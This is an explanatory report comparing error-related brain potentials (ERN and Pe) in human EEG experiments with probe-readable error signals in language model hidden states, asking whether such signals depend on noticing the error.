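# Do internal error signals in brains and neural networks depend on noticing the error?

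## What is an error signal, and what does it mean to notice an error?

A person watching a screen is told that when a spot appears on one side, they should look to the other. On some trials their eyes jump towards the spot anyway. When the experimenter asks a moment later whether that trial went well, the person may sincerely answer yes. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, can fail in a similar way. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney". The user then shows it that answer and asks whether it is correct, and the model outputs "yes".

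In both cases, something inside the system may still differ between failed and successful trials. In people, the signal consists of small voltages on the scalp that appear within half a second of the error. In language models, it is a pattern in the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. Psychologists have studied the brain signals since the early 1990s and still dispute whether the earliest one requires the person to notice the error. The same question arises in the much newer work on models, where it matters in practice because a signal that doesn't require noticing could let an outside monitor catch failures that the model's output presents as correct.

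In this report, an *error* is any response that is wrong by the standard of the task, whether or not the system notices. An *error signal* is internal activity that differs between wrong and right responses. The definition does not require the system to use that activity.

### Voltages after a wrong response

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up thousands of brain processes at once, so the response to a single error is usually too small to distinguish from the noise. Researchers recover the response by averaging the recordings over many errors.

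Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) use a typical procedure in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*. They record from 64 electrodes, 512 times a second, while people press keys in a fast letter task, and extract a window from 200 milliseconds before each key press to 600 after. From each window they subtract the mean voltage of the last 100 milliseconds before the press, so that all windows start from about the same level. They also discard windows with extreme voltages and remove the traces of eye blinks. Then they average the windows separately for each person and each kind of trial. Averaging preserves activity with a fixed timing relative to the press, while other activity tends to cancel out. The remaining noise shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so if the error response measures 5 microvolts and the background noise 20, averaging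 100 errors reduces the noise to 2.

These experiments need many errors, which experimenters usually get by making people hurry. The signals in most papers are averages over many trials, so a half-sized response could mean that the response was half-sized on every trial, or that it was full-sized on half of them and absent on the rest.

Two deflections stand out in the average for errors. The *error-related negativity* (ERN; some papers call it Ne) is a negative voltage over the front and middle of the scalp that peaks about 50 to 100 milliseconds after the error. Correct responses tend to produce a smaller dip at the same moment, so the difference between the two counts as the signal. The *error positivity* (Pe) is a slower, positive voltage further back on the scalp, roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after the error, and it is usually larger when the person notices the error. Dumsky and colleagues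 measure each as the mean voltage at five neighbouring electrodes, from 0 to 100 milliseconds for the ERN and from 200 to 500 for the Pe.

### Numbers inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. The *hidden state* is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each hidden state, or about 333,000 numbers per token.

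Nobody can read correctness off such a list by eye, so researchers train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something, such as whether the answer is wrong, from the hidden state. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

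For example, if a toy hidden state consists of the numbers 1.5 and −0.4, and the probe has weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.4, the weighted sum plus the constant is 1.0. The logistic function converts this to an estimated 73% chance that the answer is wrong.

In *LUMOS* (2026), the researchers pair each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, run both versions through the model, and take the hidden state at the last token. They train a separate linear probe on each layer and keep the layer that does best on held-out questions. The probe is linear because, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains, it should show what a hidden state encodes without being able to learn the task itself. A large classifier might work out the right answer on its own, so its success would tell us little about the model.

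Even a linear probe may predict errors by detecting how hard the question is, since hard questions get more wrong answers, without responding to anything about the particular answer. This is a concern because *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that features of the question predict much of what its correctness probe predicts. Difficulty would still count as an error signal under the thin definition above, though a much less interesting one.

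Probes are usually scored by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Some papers, including *HARISSA* (2026), instead report how often the right answer scores higher for correctness, which is equivalent.

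### What counts as noticing

Researchers ask people whether they noticed an error. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) point out in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* that every study of error awareness has sorted its trials by what participants report. Some studies give people a button to press only when they feel they made an error, while others ask them to judge every response. Models are given a prompt that contains the question and the model's answer and asks for a single letter, Y or N. A *noticed error* is therefore one that the person or model reports when given the chance.

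Papers use the term "error detection" in conflicting ways. *Neural Bases of Unconscious Error Detection in a Chinese Anagram Solution Task* reserves it for cases where the brain responds to an error but the person is unaware of it. Kumaran and colleagues use it for a model that correctly outputs N, which is nearly the opposite. The terms "noticed" and "unnoticed" avoid this confusion.

Reporting an error is evidence of access, meaning that information about the error reached whatever process produces the report. It does not show that the error felt like anything. In people, report and experience normally go together, which is why psychologists write freely of "awareness", but someone can have a faint sense of a slip and decide not to mention it. A model's report of an error implies nothing about consciousness. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026)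 trace how a model internally arrives at the confidence it states, but they leave open whether the process is introspection in any stronger sense.

Reports also depend on how much evidence a person or model needs before making one, which is the *reporting criterion*. Procedure alone can shift it. According to *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, an error button may bias people towards not reporting, since doing nothing already counts as "no error". To separate the criterion from the underlying ability, researchers compute *d′* (sensitivity):

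$$d' = z(\text{share of errors reported}) - z(\text{share of correct responses wrongly reported})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a bell curve. Someone who reports 84% of errors and wrongly reports 16% of correct responses has a d′ of 2. Someone stricter, with 50% and 2%, also has a d′ of about 2. The two can tell errors from correct responses equally well, yet the strict one leaves three times as many errors "unnoticed". For the same reason, a model that endorses most of its own wrong answers need not be blind to them.

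### Three things "depends on noticing" can mean

The claim that a signal depends on noticing the error covers at least three different claims:

- The signal occurs only on noticed errors.
- Noticing produces the signal.
- The signal produces noticing.

The claim about occurrence is that the signal appears only when the error is noticed, whatever the cause. It is false if unnoticed errors still produce, on average, a larger signal than correct responses do, even if noticed errors produce a larger one.

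If noticing an error produces the signal, perhaps as a reaction of alarm, then noticing has to come first. The timing of the ERN makes this hard to believe. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, observe that the ERN comes too early to rely on feedback from the senses, while researchers generally take conscious awareness to be slower. They suggest that the ERN may be a prerequisite for awareness of the error rather than the awareness itself.

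Desender and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument about the Pe in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*. They propose that the brain keeps gathering evidence after a response, that the Pe tracks the evidence for an error, and that the person reports an error once this evidence crosses a boundary. The height of the boundary is the reporting criterion. If the evidence builds up but doesn't reach the boundary, there would be a small Pe but no report. So a signal can cause a person to notice an error and still occur when the person doesn't notice one. Even if the signal occurred exactly when people noticed their errors, that wouldn't show whether the signal causes noticing, noticing causes the signal, or some other process causes both.

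### Readable, used, reportable

An outside observer may be able to read an error signal with electrodes or a probe. The system may act on the signal, by correcting its response or slowing down on the next one, and may also be able to report it. A signal can have some of these properties without the others.

The ERN is the best example of a signal that researchers can measure without knowing whether the brain uses it. More than thirty years after its discovery, *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* (LoTemplio, Lopes and colleagues, 2023) describes the evidence that it changes later behaviour as mixed. Likewise, a probe can find a pattern in a network's hidden state that no later layer uses. People can also use an error signal without reporting the error. *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* found that in the eye-movement task, people mostly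 look back to the correct side after errors they never report. Failing to detect a signal is weak evidence that there is none, because EEG misses activity that does not reach the scalp and a linear probe misses patterns that no weighted sum can capture.

EEG only records activity, so it cannot settle whether a system uses the information that researchers can read from the recording. In a model, researchers can test this with *activation patching*, in which they replace hidden states in one run with those from another to see whether they cause a behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues first run the model normally on a question, its answer and a request for a verdict on that answer. In a second run, they overwrite the answer's tokens with an average over many other answers, so that the model can no longer judge this one. They then copy a single hidden state from the normal run into the second run.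 If the verdicts become accurate again, that hidden state carries enough information to drive them.

A system could report an error in a response it has just chosen by using *second-order confidence*, which is computed from evidence partly independent of the evidence that produced the response, so it can contradict the response. The term comes from research on human decisions, and Kumaran and colleagues apply it to language models. Many language models run in a mode that always outputs the most probable next token. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. Confidence computed from those same probabilities can be low, which is a warning of sorts, but it can never favour "Canberra".

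### Slips and missing information

For some errors, such a second look has no information to use. Shalgi and Deouell borrow a distinction from the psychologist James Reason. A *slip* is an error made even though the system had the information needed for the right response, like a typing error in a familiar word. A *missing-information error* is made because the system lacked the knowledge or input it needed, like a wrong guess at the spelling of a word one has never seen, or a wrong key press because one blinked when the picture appeared. Reason calls this second kind a "mistake", but in ordinary English that word covers both.

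Models make both kinds of error. A model that has a price list in its prompt and copies 48 as 84 has made a slip. A model has made a missing-information error if it is asked about an event later than its training data, has no document to consult, and gives a plausible name. "Sydney" could be either. One way to find out is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it chooses the words of its answer, as Kumaran and colleagues do with 20 samples per question, and count how often it answers correctly. Fifteen correct answers out of 20 would suggest that the model has the fact and made a slip. One out of 20 is harder to classify, and the difference between the two kinds of error is probably a matter of degree.

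Shalgi and Deouell argue that a person can in principle notice any slip, but that when missing information causes an error, the same gap makes the error harder to detect. They leave such errors out of their review. Their claim is mostly right but a little too strong as a general rule, because a person or model without the right answer may still have some sign that the given one is wrong. A pupil who cannot solve a geometry problem may still see that a length of minus three must be wrong, and a model may carry some trace of a topic being unfamiliar.

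## Which brain signals appear when a person does not notice an error?

In most laboratory tasks, people notice nearly all of their errors, so researchers in the 1990s had very few unnoticed errors to average, and their evidence about noticing was indirect. In 1991, the psychologist Michael Falkenstein and his colleagues suggested that the ERN reflects a mismatch that may be unconscious, and that the Pe reflects a conscious evaluation of the error. Two later findings fitted this idea. Near-errors, in which the muscles of the wrong hand tense too weakly to press a key before the other hand responds correctly, produced an ERN but no Pe. Hypnosis nearly abolished the Pe in highly susceptible people but didn't change their ERN. But neither experiment separated noticed errors from unnoticed ones, and it isn't clear how hypnosis affects awareness.

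### Eyes that jump the wrong way

Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) made this separation in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*. They asked people to look away from a flash, a task in which people's eyes often jump the wrong way without their realising it.

Fifteen students at the University of Amsterdam each did 800 trials. In each trial, the student looked at a dot in the middle of the screen, with a square outline on each of its four sides. The dot vanished, and 200 milliseconds later a white circle flashed in one of the squares for about a tenth of a second. The student had to look at the opposite square as fast as possible. One second after the flash, a cross appeared where the student should have looked, and the student pressed the space bar only if they thought their eyes had moved towards the flash.

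Two distortions had to be removed. Moving eyes produce voltages, so the researchers analysed only leftward and rightward movements and averaged the two directions to cancel these voltages. Errors also started much sooner after the flash than correct movements did, so the brain's response to the flash would have overlapped differently with the two. To match the timing, the researchers compared the errors with roughly the fastest tenth of correct trials.

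| | Noticed errors | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trials | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| Start of the wrong movement after the flash | 194 ms | 200 ms |
| Size of the wrong movement | 8.7° | 7.8° |
| Time until the eyes turned back | 314 ms | 200 ms |
| Start of a correct movement on the next trial | 349 ms | 321 ms |

The students missed about 60% of their errors. On 1.5% of trials, they pressed the bar to report an error even though their eyes had gone the right way. These group averages correspond to a d′ of about 1.8, so the students could tell errors from correct movements fairly well, but their reporting criterion was strict.

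Noticed and unnoticed errors both produced a clear ERN, which peaked about 80 milliseconds after the eyes began to move. The ERN did not differ reliably between them (p = .28, meaning that if noticing had no effect on the ERN, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in 28% of such experiments). The Pe, however, was much larger on noticed errors (p < .003).

Unnoticed errors in this experiment still produced a slightly larger positive voltage than correct trials did (p = .047, just under the usual threshold of .05), although later papers often cite it for the claim that the Pe occurs only when people notice their errors. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues suggest that this small difference in voltage comes from errors that students half noticed and decided not to report. That is plausible, but such errors would also have contributed to the ERN on unnoticed errors, and we can't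 tell how much from the averages.

The task is useful because the students had the information they needed. Their eyes turned back towards the correct side after about 97% of errors, whether or not the students noticed the error. So these errors were slips, and something in the brain had registered both where the eyes should go and that they were not pointed there.

It is less clear why people miss such errors. An error's size and the speed of its correction don't determine whether a person notices it, since noticed and unnoticed errors overlapped a lot on both measures. One proposal is that noticing depends on attention, which can move separately from the eyes. If attention follows the eyes to the flash, the person notices the error and takes longer to correct it because both have to move back. If attention goes straight to the correct side, the person thinks they looked there from the start,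 even though their eyes arrive late. This would explain why the students took longer to correct the errors they noticed, but not why those errors were larger movements.

### When the ERN follows belief

A year earlier, the psychologists Scheffers and Coles had reported nearly the opposite result. In their experiment, people saw a row of five letters and pressed one key if the target letter was an H and another if it was an S. The surrounding letters were sometimes those assigned to the other key. The researchers also reduced the contrast between the letters and the background, so people were often unsure what they had seen. After each trial, people rated their response on a five-point scale from "sure incorrect" to "sure correct".

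The size of the ERN varied with how people rated their accuracy, whether or not they were right. It was small when people made an error but were sure they were correct, and large on the few trials where they were correct but sure they had made an error.

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues think this result arises because the letters were faint, so it may not show that the ERN depends on noticing the error. A person might see an H when the screen shows an S. If they press the H key, the response is wrong but matches what they saw, so the brain has no discrepancy to detect. If their finger slips and they press the S key, the response happens to be right but conflicts with what they saw, and the brain produces an ERN. The rating and the ERN match in both cases because both rely on the same faulty perception, even if neither depends on the other.

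On this account, the errors that were followed by little ERN were caused by missing information, unlike the slips in the eye-movement task. The account fits the data well and also explains the large ERN after correct responses, which a detector of actual errors should not produce. But it was proposed after the fact, and an ERN that depended on noticing the error would have shown the same pattern, so this experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

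### Why later experiments disagree

Experiments since then have come out on both sides. The literature summary in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* cites seven EEG studies that found no relationship between the ERN and noticing, and five that found one. Eleven of the twelve used one of three kinds of task:

| Task | Studies with no reliable difference in the ERN | Studies with a larger ERN on noticed errors |
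|---|---|---|
| Looking away from a flash | 2 | 1 |
| Judging faint or masked stimuli | 0 | 3 |
| Withholding a key press under two rules at once | 4 | 1 |

The studies with faint or masked stimuli all found a larger ERN on noticed errors, as expected if missing information weakens both the ERN and the person's chance of noticing the error. But missing information can't fully explain the difference. In *Error Awareness Revisited*, Wessel, Danielmeier and Ullsperger (2011) had people look away from a flash, and found a larger ERN on noticed errors even though nobody had trouble seeing the flash. One of their experiments used the same layout and timing as the Amsterdam study.

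All but one of the studies in the third group asked people to press a button when they noticed an error. The other asked them to bet on their accuracy. Having to press a button discourages reporting, so some of the "unnoticed" errors were probably noticed but not reported. This would shrink any real difference in the ERN between noticed and unnoticed errors.

Jan Wessel reviewed thirteen studies in 2012 and, as Shalgi and Deouell recount, rejected both the quality of the stimuli and whether people corrected their errors as explanations for the split in results. He suspected that some studies were too small, because several that found no significant difference still had a numerical one.

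Suppose noticing an error enlarges the ERN, on average, by half the standard deviation of that effect across people. An experiment with 15 participants would have only about a 44% chance of detecting this at the usual significance threshold, and raising the chance to 80% would take about 34 participants. The p-value of .28 in the Amsterdam experiment is therefore weak evidence that the ERN is the same for noticed and unnoticed errors.

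*Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* reports EEG from 32 people. They judged whether numbers were above or below 55, and pressed a separate key for two special numbers and for any number that repeated the one before. After every response they had to say whether it was correct, which avoids the bias of having people press a button only when they notice an error. They made errors on about 13% of trials and noticed 58% of those errors.

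The ERN was larger on noticed errors, but the difference fell just short of significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = .057). When they also controlled for small variations in the timing of the trials, the p-value fell to .036. Because its significance depended on this one control, the result is weak evidence on its own. The difference in the Pe was clearer (p = .006). The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from the EEG of a single trial whether the person had noticed the error. It was most accurate when it used activity about 258 milliseconds after the response, in the time range of the Pe, with 64% accuracy compared with 50% by chance.

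Averaging voltages can also apparently miss a difference in early error processing that shows up in another measure of the same recordings. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, used a task in which people press a key for some stimuli and hold back for others. The ERN, which is measured by averaging voltages, did not differ significantly between noticed and unnoticed errors. But theta rhythms, which have 4 to 8 cycles per second, were stronger on noticed errors.

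Pooled analyses also suggest that noticing an error affects these signals, but they do not settle the question. *Error-related potentials and error awareness*, a bachelor's thesis from the University of Skövde in Sweden, combined the available EEG studies and found a significant effect of noticing on both the ERN and the Pe, though from very few studies with similar designs. Orr and Hester pooled data from 56 people in three brain-scanning studies and found more activity on noticed errors in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which many researchers regard as the source of the ERN. One of those studies had found no such difference on its own. Shalgi and Deouell are not convinced by the re-analysis.

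A larger scanning study, *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study* (2022), also found more activity on noticed errors in the anterior cingulate and in the supplementary motor area behind it. Brain scans measure changes in blood flow over several seconds, so they can't separate activity in the first 100 milliseconds from later activity. The location doesn't help much either, because the study found activity in areas linked to both the Pe and the ERN. The cingulate activity was centred towards the front of the region, which Herrmann and colleagues had linked to the Pe in 2004. They had linked the ERN to the rear of the cingulate and the supplementary motor area.

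On balance, the ERN is probably somewhat larger when people notice an error. But noticing is not necessary, since unnoticed errors in the Amsterdam experiment also clearly produced an ERN.

Studies agree that the Pe is larger after noticed errors, but the comparison is not always fair. In *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness* (Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois, 2011), 14 students saw two faces in a row and had to press a key only if the expressions were the same. They produced a Pe after errors they noticed and none after errors they missed. But the missed errors came mainly from the hardest faces, halfway between neutral and fearful. In the harder part of the experiment, missed errors took as long as correct responses, while noticed errors were faster. This suggests that when students missed an error, they had often seen the two expressions as the same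 and pressed as they would for a real match. If so, the missing Pe mainly shows that people don't respond to errors they had no way to detect.

Dhar and colleagues also estimated which brain areas produced the voltages. After the Pe, the right orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, became active on both noticed and unnoticed errors but not on correct key presses. This may be a late error signal that doesn't require noticing the error. However, people can only make an error in this task when the expression changes, and can only press correctly when it stays the same, so the activity could also be a response to the change.

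### Typing without seeing the words

Looking away from a flash is a simple act that people may perform without much awareness. Typing is more demanding, and experienced typists make many slips. In *Electrophysiological correlates of monitoring in typing with and without visual feedback*, Pinet and Nozari dictated 352 seven- or eight-letter words to 16 fast typists, who had two seconds to type each one. The typists saw the letters appear as usual for half of the words. For the other half, the screen stayed blank until they had typed the word and judged whether it was correct.

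With the screen blank, the typists reported 54% of their errors. On average, the errors produced an ERN but no clear Pe. When the researchers separated reported from unreported errors, the reported ones showed a Pe (1.6 microvolts) and the unreported ones did not (−0.5), a significant difference. The ERN showed no such difference and was, if anything, stronger on unreported errors, at −2.0 microvolts compared with −1.2 for all errors together.

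This repeats the Amsterdam pattern in a very different task, but the numbers are rough. The ERN on unreported errors varied so much between typists that its average of −2.0 has a standard error of about 1. Keystrokes also came about 130 milliseconds apart, so the Pe for one letter overlapped with the brain's activity for the next two or three. The researchers subtracted the average signal for correct keystrokes at the same position in the word, but this removes only the part of the overlap that errors and correct keystrokes share.

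When the typists could see the text, the pattern reversed. A Pe began about 150 milliseconds after the wrong keystroke, and there was no clear ERN. Pinet and Nozari interpret this to mean that typists rely less on internal monitoring when they can read their errors on the screen. Pinet and Nozari had expected the Pe, because visible errors are easy to notice. The missing ERN is more surprising, and it suggests that a person can make a slip, see it, and fix it without a measurable early signal, at least in an average over so few people.

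### Slowing down and correcting

After an error, people tend to respond more slowly on the next trial. In the Amsterdam experiment, they did so only after errors they had noticed. Their next correct movement took 349 milliseconds to start after a noticed error and 321 after an unnoticed one, compared with 323 for correct movements overall. Since the ERN was about equally large for noticed and unnoticed errors, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues conclude that the process behind it does not directly cause the slowing.

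The slowing may have a simpler explanation. The students pressed the space bar only after errors they noticed, and the press cut the trial short, so they had made an extra movement and had less time before the next flash. In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, people pressed a key to judge every response, which removes this difference. They still slowed down by 11.5 milliseconds after noticed errors, but not measurably after unnoticed ones. So the effect seems real, if small. Other experiments have found no slowing after errors, or even faster responses.

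In that study, the size of the brain signals on an error did not predict how slowly the same person responded on the next trial. But people whose ERN differed more between noticed and unnoticed errors tended to slow down more after noticed ones (r = −0.39, p = .045; the correlation is negative because the ERN is a negative voltage). This correlation is weak evidence, because the study had only about 30 people and the p-value is close to the threshold.

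People can, however, correct an error without noticing it. In the eye-movement task, they corrected unnoticed errors faster than noticed ones, after 200 milliseconds instead of 314. Researchers have recorded a signal similar to the ERN when people respond too late and have nothing to correct, so the ERN does not necessarily trigger correction.

Correcting a typing error is more complex than turning one's eyes back, because the typist must stop, press backspace, type another letter and carry on from the right place. Some theories hold that such corrections require conscious control. Pinet and Nozari (2022) tested this in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, using 14,841 typing errors from two online experiments without EEG. Typists could see their text, and after each word they reported whether they had made an error, even if they had corrected it. In the first experiment,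 they reported no error on 173 (19.2%) of the 900 trials on which they had used backspace.

Some of these participants might have pressed the wrong key or misunderstood the question. In the second experiment, people therefore typed out "yes" or "no", and the researchers asked about the error and the correction separately. The share of corrections without a reported error fell to 10.3% (394 of 3,817). On these 394 trials, the researchers also asked whether the person had tried to correct anything, which was a strong clue that they had. In 241 cases, the person still said no.

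They might also have noticed the correction and forgotten it by the end of the word. Pinet and Nozari reject this explanation. People usually remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, so forgotten corrections should cluster in the middle, but the share of unreported corrections was highest at the first and last letters. Ruling out forgetting on this basis seems too strong, because memory for lists may be a poor guide to what people remember of a keystroke they made a second or two earlier.

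A bigger worry is that on 825 trials in the second experiment, people said they had tried to correct an error when they had not touched backspace. They may also have answered carelessly on some of the trials where they denied making a correction.

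## Were the unnoticed errors really unnoticed?

Some of the typists who denied correcting a word may have faintly sensed the error and decided not to mention it. If the same happened in the EEG experiments, some of the errors labelled "unnoticed" were in fact half-noticed, and those could account for all of the ERN in the average for "unnoticed" errors.

### How a mixture can look like an unconscious signal

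Signal detection theory, the source of d′, treats reporting an error as a decision based on uncertain evidence. Suppose this evidence averages 0 for correct responses and 2 for errors, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, which gives a d′ of 2. Someone who reports an error only when the evidence exceeds 2 will leave half of their errors unreported. The evidence for these unreported errors still averages 1.2, which is closer to the average for all errors than to the average for correct responses.

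The students in the Amsterdam eye-movement experiment had a d′ of about 1.8 and reported 40% of their errors. If their criterion had been halfway between the average evidence for errors and the average for correct movements, they would have reported about 82% of their errors, but also wrongly reported 18% of their correct movements. On this model, about 70% of the unreported errors came with evidence more typical of an error than of a correct movement. This estimate is rough because it uses group averages and assumes two bell curves of equal width.

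The theory doesn't specify what evidence below the criterion is like for the person. They may feel a doubt they don't report, or they may be unaware of the evidence, in which case the error signal would be truly unconscious.

Some invented numbers show how silent doubts could distort an average. Suppose the ERN is −10 microvolts on errors people notice and −2 on errors they miss, and that correct responses also produce −2. So in this example, the brain never detects an error that the person misses. Now suppose that people noticed 40% of the errors they didn't report. The average for unreported errors is then:

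$$0.4 \times (-10) + 0.6 \times (-2) = -5.2$$

A researcher who compares −5.2 with the −2 for correct responses would conclude, wrongly, that the brain responds to errors without the person noticing.

The mixture reduces the difference between reported and unreported errors from 8 microvolts to 4.8, so it doesn't fully explain why many experiments found no difference. Some of the reported errors may have been guesses, which would also weaken the average signal for reported errors, or the experiments may have been too small to detect the remaining difference.

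### Betting on having been right

Betting can separate errors people doubted from errors they missed completely, because people can lose money by not reporting a doubt. In *Is any awareness necessary for an Ne?*, Shalgi and Deouell (2012) asked 22 students to judge each of their responses and then bet money on the judgement.

The students saw three shapes in a row for 120 milliseconds. They pressed YES if one of them was the current target shape, or if either outer shape matched the middle one regardless of size, and NO otherwise. Before responding, they had to wait for a cross to change colour, 400 milliseconds after the shapes vanished, because delaying responses makes people notice fewer of their errors. They then marked their response as correct or wrong and bet one, two or three credits on this judgement, winning the credits if it was right and losing them if it was wrong. Students who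 called a response correct but suspected an error therefore had a reason to bet low.

The students responded correctly on 86% of trials, reported 50% of their errors, and wrongly reported 2% of their correct responses as errors. Their bets seem to have reflected how sure they were. Responses were right 53% of the time when the student then made the lowest bet, and 91% when they made the highest.

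With all bets combined, the experiment gave the familiar result that errors produced a larger ERN than correct responses, with no significant difference between reported and unreported errors (p = .09). But when the researchers looked only at high bets, for the 12 students who had made more than 20 of them on both kinds of error, the ERN was larger on reported errors than on unreported ones (p < .01). When students bet high that a wrong response was right, the ERN was no larger than after correct responses (p = .68).

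Eight students made enough low bets to analyse. When they were unsure, the ERN was about the same size after correct responses, reported errors and unreported errors.

Only three students made enough of both high and low bets for a comparison within the same person, so Shalgi and Deouell compared nine confident students with eight hesitant ones, using all of their bets. The hesitant students had a larger ERN on unreported errors (p < .05), but the groups did not differ on reported errors or correct responses. We would expect this if hesitant people leave more half-noticed errors unreported. The hesitant students were also less accurate (82.5% compared with 87.9%), so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

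The finding that confident misses produce no extra ERN comes from 12 people. If the true difference from correct responses were half the standard deviation of that difference across people, an experiment of this size would have about a 35% chance of detecting it. The way the researchers measured the ERN makes the finding a little more convincing. They measured it around the lowest point of each person's average within 150 milliseconds of the response. Averages over fewer trials are noisier and tend to dip lower, and there were far fewer unreported errors than correct responses, so this method should have made the ERN look larger on the unreported errors.

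### Did the students take in the shapes?

A student could also be confident in a wrong response because they never had the information needed to doubt it. Suppose the left and middle shapes match, but the student doesn't spot this in the 120 milliseconds the shapes are on the screen. The student then presses NO and bets high. This is a missing-information error, like those with the faint letters in Scheffers and Coles's experiment, so there should be no ERN whether or not the ERN depends on noticing.

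Shalgi and Deouell think this is unlikely, because the shapes were clearly visible and the students were right more than 85% of the time. But we can't infer much about the few trials that went wrong from high overall accuracy. Half of the trials contained a target or a match. If a student overlooked 28% of these, pressed NO whenever they did, and made no other errors, they would still be right 86% of the time.

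The response times don't suggest hasty slips either. Errors took about 70 milliseconds longer than correct responses, whether or not the students reported them. Errors from pressing a key too early are usually fast, and the students had to wait about half a second after the shapes appeared before responding. Shalgi and Deouell also count momentary lapses of attention as slips. But someone whose attention lapses while the shapes are on the screen may not take them in at all, leaving the brain with as little information as a blink would.

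Selecting the high bets probably makes this problem worse. Students who see the match but press the wrong key have the information to doubt their response, so they will report many of these errors or bet low on them. Students who miss the match lack that information, so the confident misses probably contain a larger share of missing-information errors than the unreported errors as a whole. Nobody has checked this trial by trial, but it would explain the missing ERN at least as well as a lack of awareness does.

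Telling the two explanations apart requires independent evidence that the person had the right answer. The Amsterdam experiment had this evidence, because the students' eyes turned back towards the correct side after nearly all of their errors, but it didn't measure their confidence. An experiment could add bets to the eye-movement task and analyse only the trials where people corrected an error and then bet heavily that they hadn't made one. If these errors still produced a larger ERN than correct movements did, neither half-noticing nor missing information could easily explain the difference.

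### Paying people to report more errors

Experimenters can also change the reporting criterion directly. Steinhauser and Yeung (2010), in *Decision Processes in Human Performance Monitoring*, showed 16 people two boxes of random black and white pixels for 160 milliseconds and asked which was brighter. Half a second after they answered, the word "error?" appeared, and they pressed the space bar if they thought they had been wrong.

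In the strict half of the experiment, people lost ten pence for reporting an error they had not made and two pence for failing to report a real one. In the lenient half, the researchers swapped the penalties. Correct judgements earned two pence throughout. People reported 43% of their errors in the strict half and wrongly reported 5% of their correct responses as errors. In the lenient half, the figures rose to 82% and 21%. Their d′ hardly changed (1.66 and 1.82), so the incentives mainly shifted their criterion for reporting an error.

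If people half notice many errors and the ERN grows with noticing, then lenient incentives should reduce the average ERN on reported errors by adding half-noticed errors to that group. Steinhauser and Yeung found no such change, but the Pe on reported errors fell from 4.6 to 1.4 microvolts. They take this to mean that the Pe reflects the strength of the evidence for an error.

Shalgi and Deouell say in their later review that this is hard to reconcile with their own results. They suggest that the type of task may matter, or that changing incentives may not change participants' confidence or awareness. The second suggestion does little to resolve the conflict. If the incentives changed only what people reported, the errors reported under lenient incentives should have included more doubtful ones, and the ERN should still have shrunk.

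A simpler reason not to make too much of the unchanged ERN is that an experiment with 16 people would usually miss a change as small as the one expected here. Under strict incentives, the ERN was larger on reported errors than on unreported ones, but the difference only just reached significance (t = 2.18). About 47% of the errors that people reported under lenient incentives would have gone unreported under strict ones, so the ERN on reported errors should have shrunk by at most about half of that difference.

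Steinhauser and Yeung propose that the ERN and noticing occur together because both depend on how the error came about. Reported errors were faster than unreported ones (376 versus 436 milliseconds). If someone presses a key before they have finished processing the boxes, the processing continues and soon favours the other key. This could produce a large ERN and also make the error easy to notice, without either one causing the other. If the wrong box simply looked brighter, the ERN would not be large and the error would not be easy to notice. This is plausible, and it would also explain why changing the incentives had no visible effect on the ERN, since they did little to change how people made their errors.

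### What larger samples can and cannot settle

The best support for the idea that the early experiments were too small comes from *Error-related anterior cingulate cortex activity and the prediction of conscious error awareness* (2012), in which Orr and Hester pooled brain scans from 56 people. Participants saw a series of colour names and pressed a button for each one, unless the word repeated or its ink colour signalled them not to press. If they noticed that they had pressed by mistake, they pressed a different button on the next word.

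The three samples had 13, 16 and 27 people. According to *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study*, only the largest had on its own shown more cingulate activity on reported errors than on unreported ones. The difference appeared when Orr and Hester combined the samples, and again in the later study's 402 participants. We would expect this pattern from a real but modest effect.

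Whether the effect concerns the ERN is less clear. Orr and Hester acknowledge that another group has traced the ERN to the posterior cingulate cortex, where their own scans showed no error-related activity. They also checked whether hasty responses could explain the result. Reported errors were faster in this study too, but people whose errors were faster did not have more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate. This counts slightly against Steinhauser and Yeung's explanation, though comparing people is a weak test of what happens from one trial to the next.

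Testing more participants also wouldn't fix trials that were labelled wrongly. In this task, a person who noticed an error but forgot to switch buttons about a second later would count as not having noticed it.

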